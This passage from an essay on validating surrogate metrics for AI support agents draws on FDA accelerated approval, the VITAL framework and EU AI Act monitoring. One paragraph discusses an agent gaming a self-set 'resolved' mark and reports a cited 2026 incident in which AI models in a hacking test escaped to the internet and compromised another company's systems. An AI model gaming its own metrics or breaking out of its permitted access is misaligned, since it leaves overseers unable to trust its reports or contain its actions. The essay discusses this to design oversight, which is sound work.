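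A late result should also worry the shop. Drugs that extended survival converted to regular approval in a median of 2.2 years and the others in 3.7, and Tibau and colleagues suggest that doctors treat a delay as a warning. Under the FDA's system, a drug stays on sale until someone acts to remove it. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 during the study period. The shop could instead have a provisional release end automatically on a set date unless the outcome data support it.

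People can also apply the middle grade so loosely that it means very little. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. IFP points out that several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid didn't reliably slow the disease. The FDA's statisticians also found no link between the change in amyloid and patients' results in the drug's main trials. In 2016 the agency had approved eteplirsen, for a muscle-wasting disease, after a small trial showed a small rise in a muscle protein. It then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and no completed study had confirmed a benefit when the Federation of American Scientists described the case. An organization that accepts a weak metric once, under pressure, should expect people to cite that decision the next time.

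Many drugs skip the middle grade. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a July 2026 study of adult cancer drugs over two decades. Most of the approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates. The equivalent at the shop would be a full release based on marked tickets, with no plan to check on customers later. This is probably the more common mistake among agent operators too, since nothing requires them to have a provisional stage.

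### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Agents change much faster than drugs. The shop may edit its prompt every week, while a two-week comparison with outcomes takes three weeks to finish. The shop therefore validates a metric for one kind of change rather than for each version. The evidence carries over to the next change of that kind, as evidence on blood pressure carries over to another drug of the same class. If the measurement changes, the shop can run the old and new methods on the same tickets to link the results. The Duke-Margolis proposals include planning such "bridging" studies in advance.

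That answer works for prompt edits but not for new models. Even with 100 past changes in the log, one in five of Schultzberg's simulated release rules exceeded its error limit. A team that switches models four times a year would need 25 years to collect 100 switches, and the early ones would be of little use for predicting the late ones. The team should therefore measure outcomes each time it switches models.

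Another objection is that teams put effort into surrogates when the outcome is often easy to measure. This is largely correct for refunds and address changes, which is why teams must give a reason on the sheet for not measuring the outcome. A team that can't give one should drop the surrogate for that decision. The remaining cases for surrogates are decisions that have to be made tonight, harms that staff can find only by reading transcripts, and jobs whose results take months. Medicine has few outcomes that are easy to measure, so its methods can make surrogates look more necessary for agents than they are.

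Small operators have a different problem, which is that they get too few tickets to detect changes quickly. A shop that gets 200 tickets a week would need about 38 weeks to detect a 3-point fall in true resolution, and by then it would have changed the agent again. It could use its vendor's evidence instead, and Burugupalli and colleagues give sensible conditions for doing so. The earlier tests must have covered a similar use and the same configuration, nothing important may have changed since, and each result must support the specific claim. Few vendors publish enough detail for a customer to check whether these conditions are met.

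A small shop's staff can check all 200 tickets in about 17 hours a week, and the shop could detect a 10-point fall in less than four weeks. It can therefore catch serious failures without any surrogate. But it can't validate a metric from its own data, so its metrics should stay at the candidate grade.

The hardest objection to answer is that the shop's agent, unlike a drug, reports its own results, because it sets the "resolved" mark itself.

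Medicine partly shares this problem, because the company that profits from a drug usually pays for its trials. Regulators therefore set conditions on the trials, and they can withdraw an accelerated approval if the company publishes misleading promotional material. But the company's interest in good results doesn't change what the drug does in the body, whereas training an agent on a metric can change how the agent behaves.

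The best reply is to take the measurement out of the agent's reach, for instance by having the ticket system set the mark after checking the ledger. This assumes that the agent can't get around the restriction, which needs testing. Burugupalli and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, exploited a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software, reached the internet and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The shop's agent is unlikely to do this, but staff should at least confirm that its credentials can't alter the ledger. The objection still holds for any metric that the agent can write to, and no statistical test borrowed from medicine removes it.

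### VITAL and the EU's monitoring duty

The sheet covers one metric, whereas VITAL covers the whole agent. Burugupalli and colleagues at AstraZeneca, IQVIA, NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine published VITAL in 2026, based on 113 sources, a comparison of existing rules and interviews with 18 experts. VITAL's users define the agent's context and risk, set up controls such as limited permissions, test its behavior step by step, and document the evidence.

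The amount of evidence required depends on a risk score:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The autonomy score runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules. The score should reflect what the agent could reach if a control failed, as well as what it is supposed to do. Scores for the other factors start at 1 and rise as the agent's actions become harder to undo, harder to explain or more dangerous to patients.

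The shop's agent, for example, carries out approved actions within limits, which scores 7. Refunds are partly reversible and the agent's reasons are partly clear, and each of these multiplies the score by 1.25. With no patients involved, the last multiplier is 1, so the score is 7 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1, or 10.9, just above the "high" threshold of 10. A milder set of multipliers that Burugupalli and colleagues also tried gives 7 × 1.1 × 1.1, or 8.5, which is "moderate". Three of their own four examples also changed category under the milder set. They state that the numbers are illustrative and that each organization should set its own, so the score works best as a starting point for discussion.

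VITAL requires a monitoring plan with metrics, alert thresholds and triggers for revalidation. Its description of that plan doesn't mention any need for evidence that the metrics predict outcomes, so the sheet would add that requirement. The framework is also unproven. Its developers plan to test it for 12 to 18 months on three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. The proposed main measures are whether assessors agree on the risk category, how long decisions take, and what share of failures listed in advance the tests detect. These are surrogates too, since a framework could do well on all of them without preventing harm.

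VITAL is voluntary, but Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and human oversight. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. The shop's support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

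The original timetable applied the duty to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, so providers need to check which date now applies to them. The Commission also proposed replacing the compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance.

Burugupalli and colleagues found that the AI Act and the other rules they compared are broadly consistent on the need for monitoring throughout a system's life, but give little detail on how to reconstruct what an agent did. Article 72 requires "relevant" data but includes no test of relevance. A hiring company could therefore write a plan that tracks uptime and completed screenings, and learn very little about whether its agent rejects good candidates. To find out, it would have to interview a random sample of the people the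 agent turned down.
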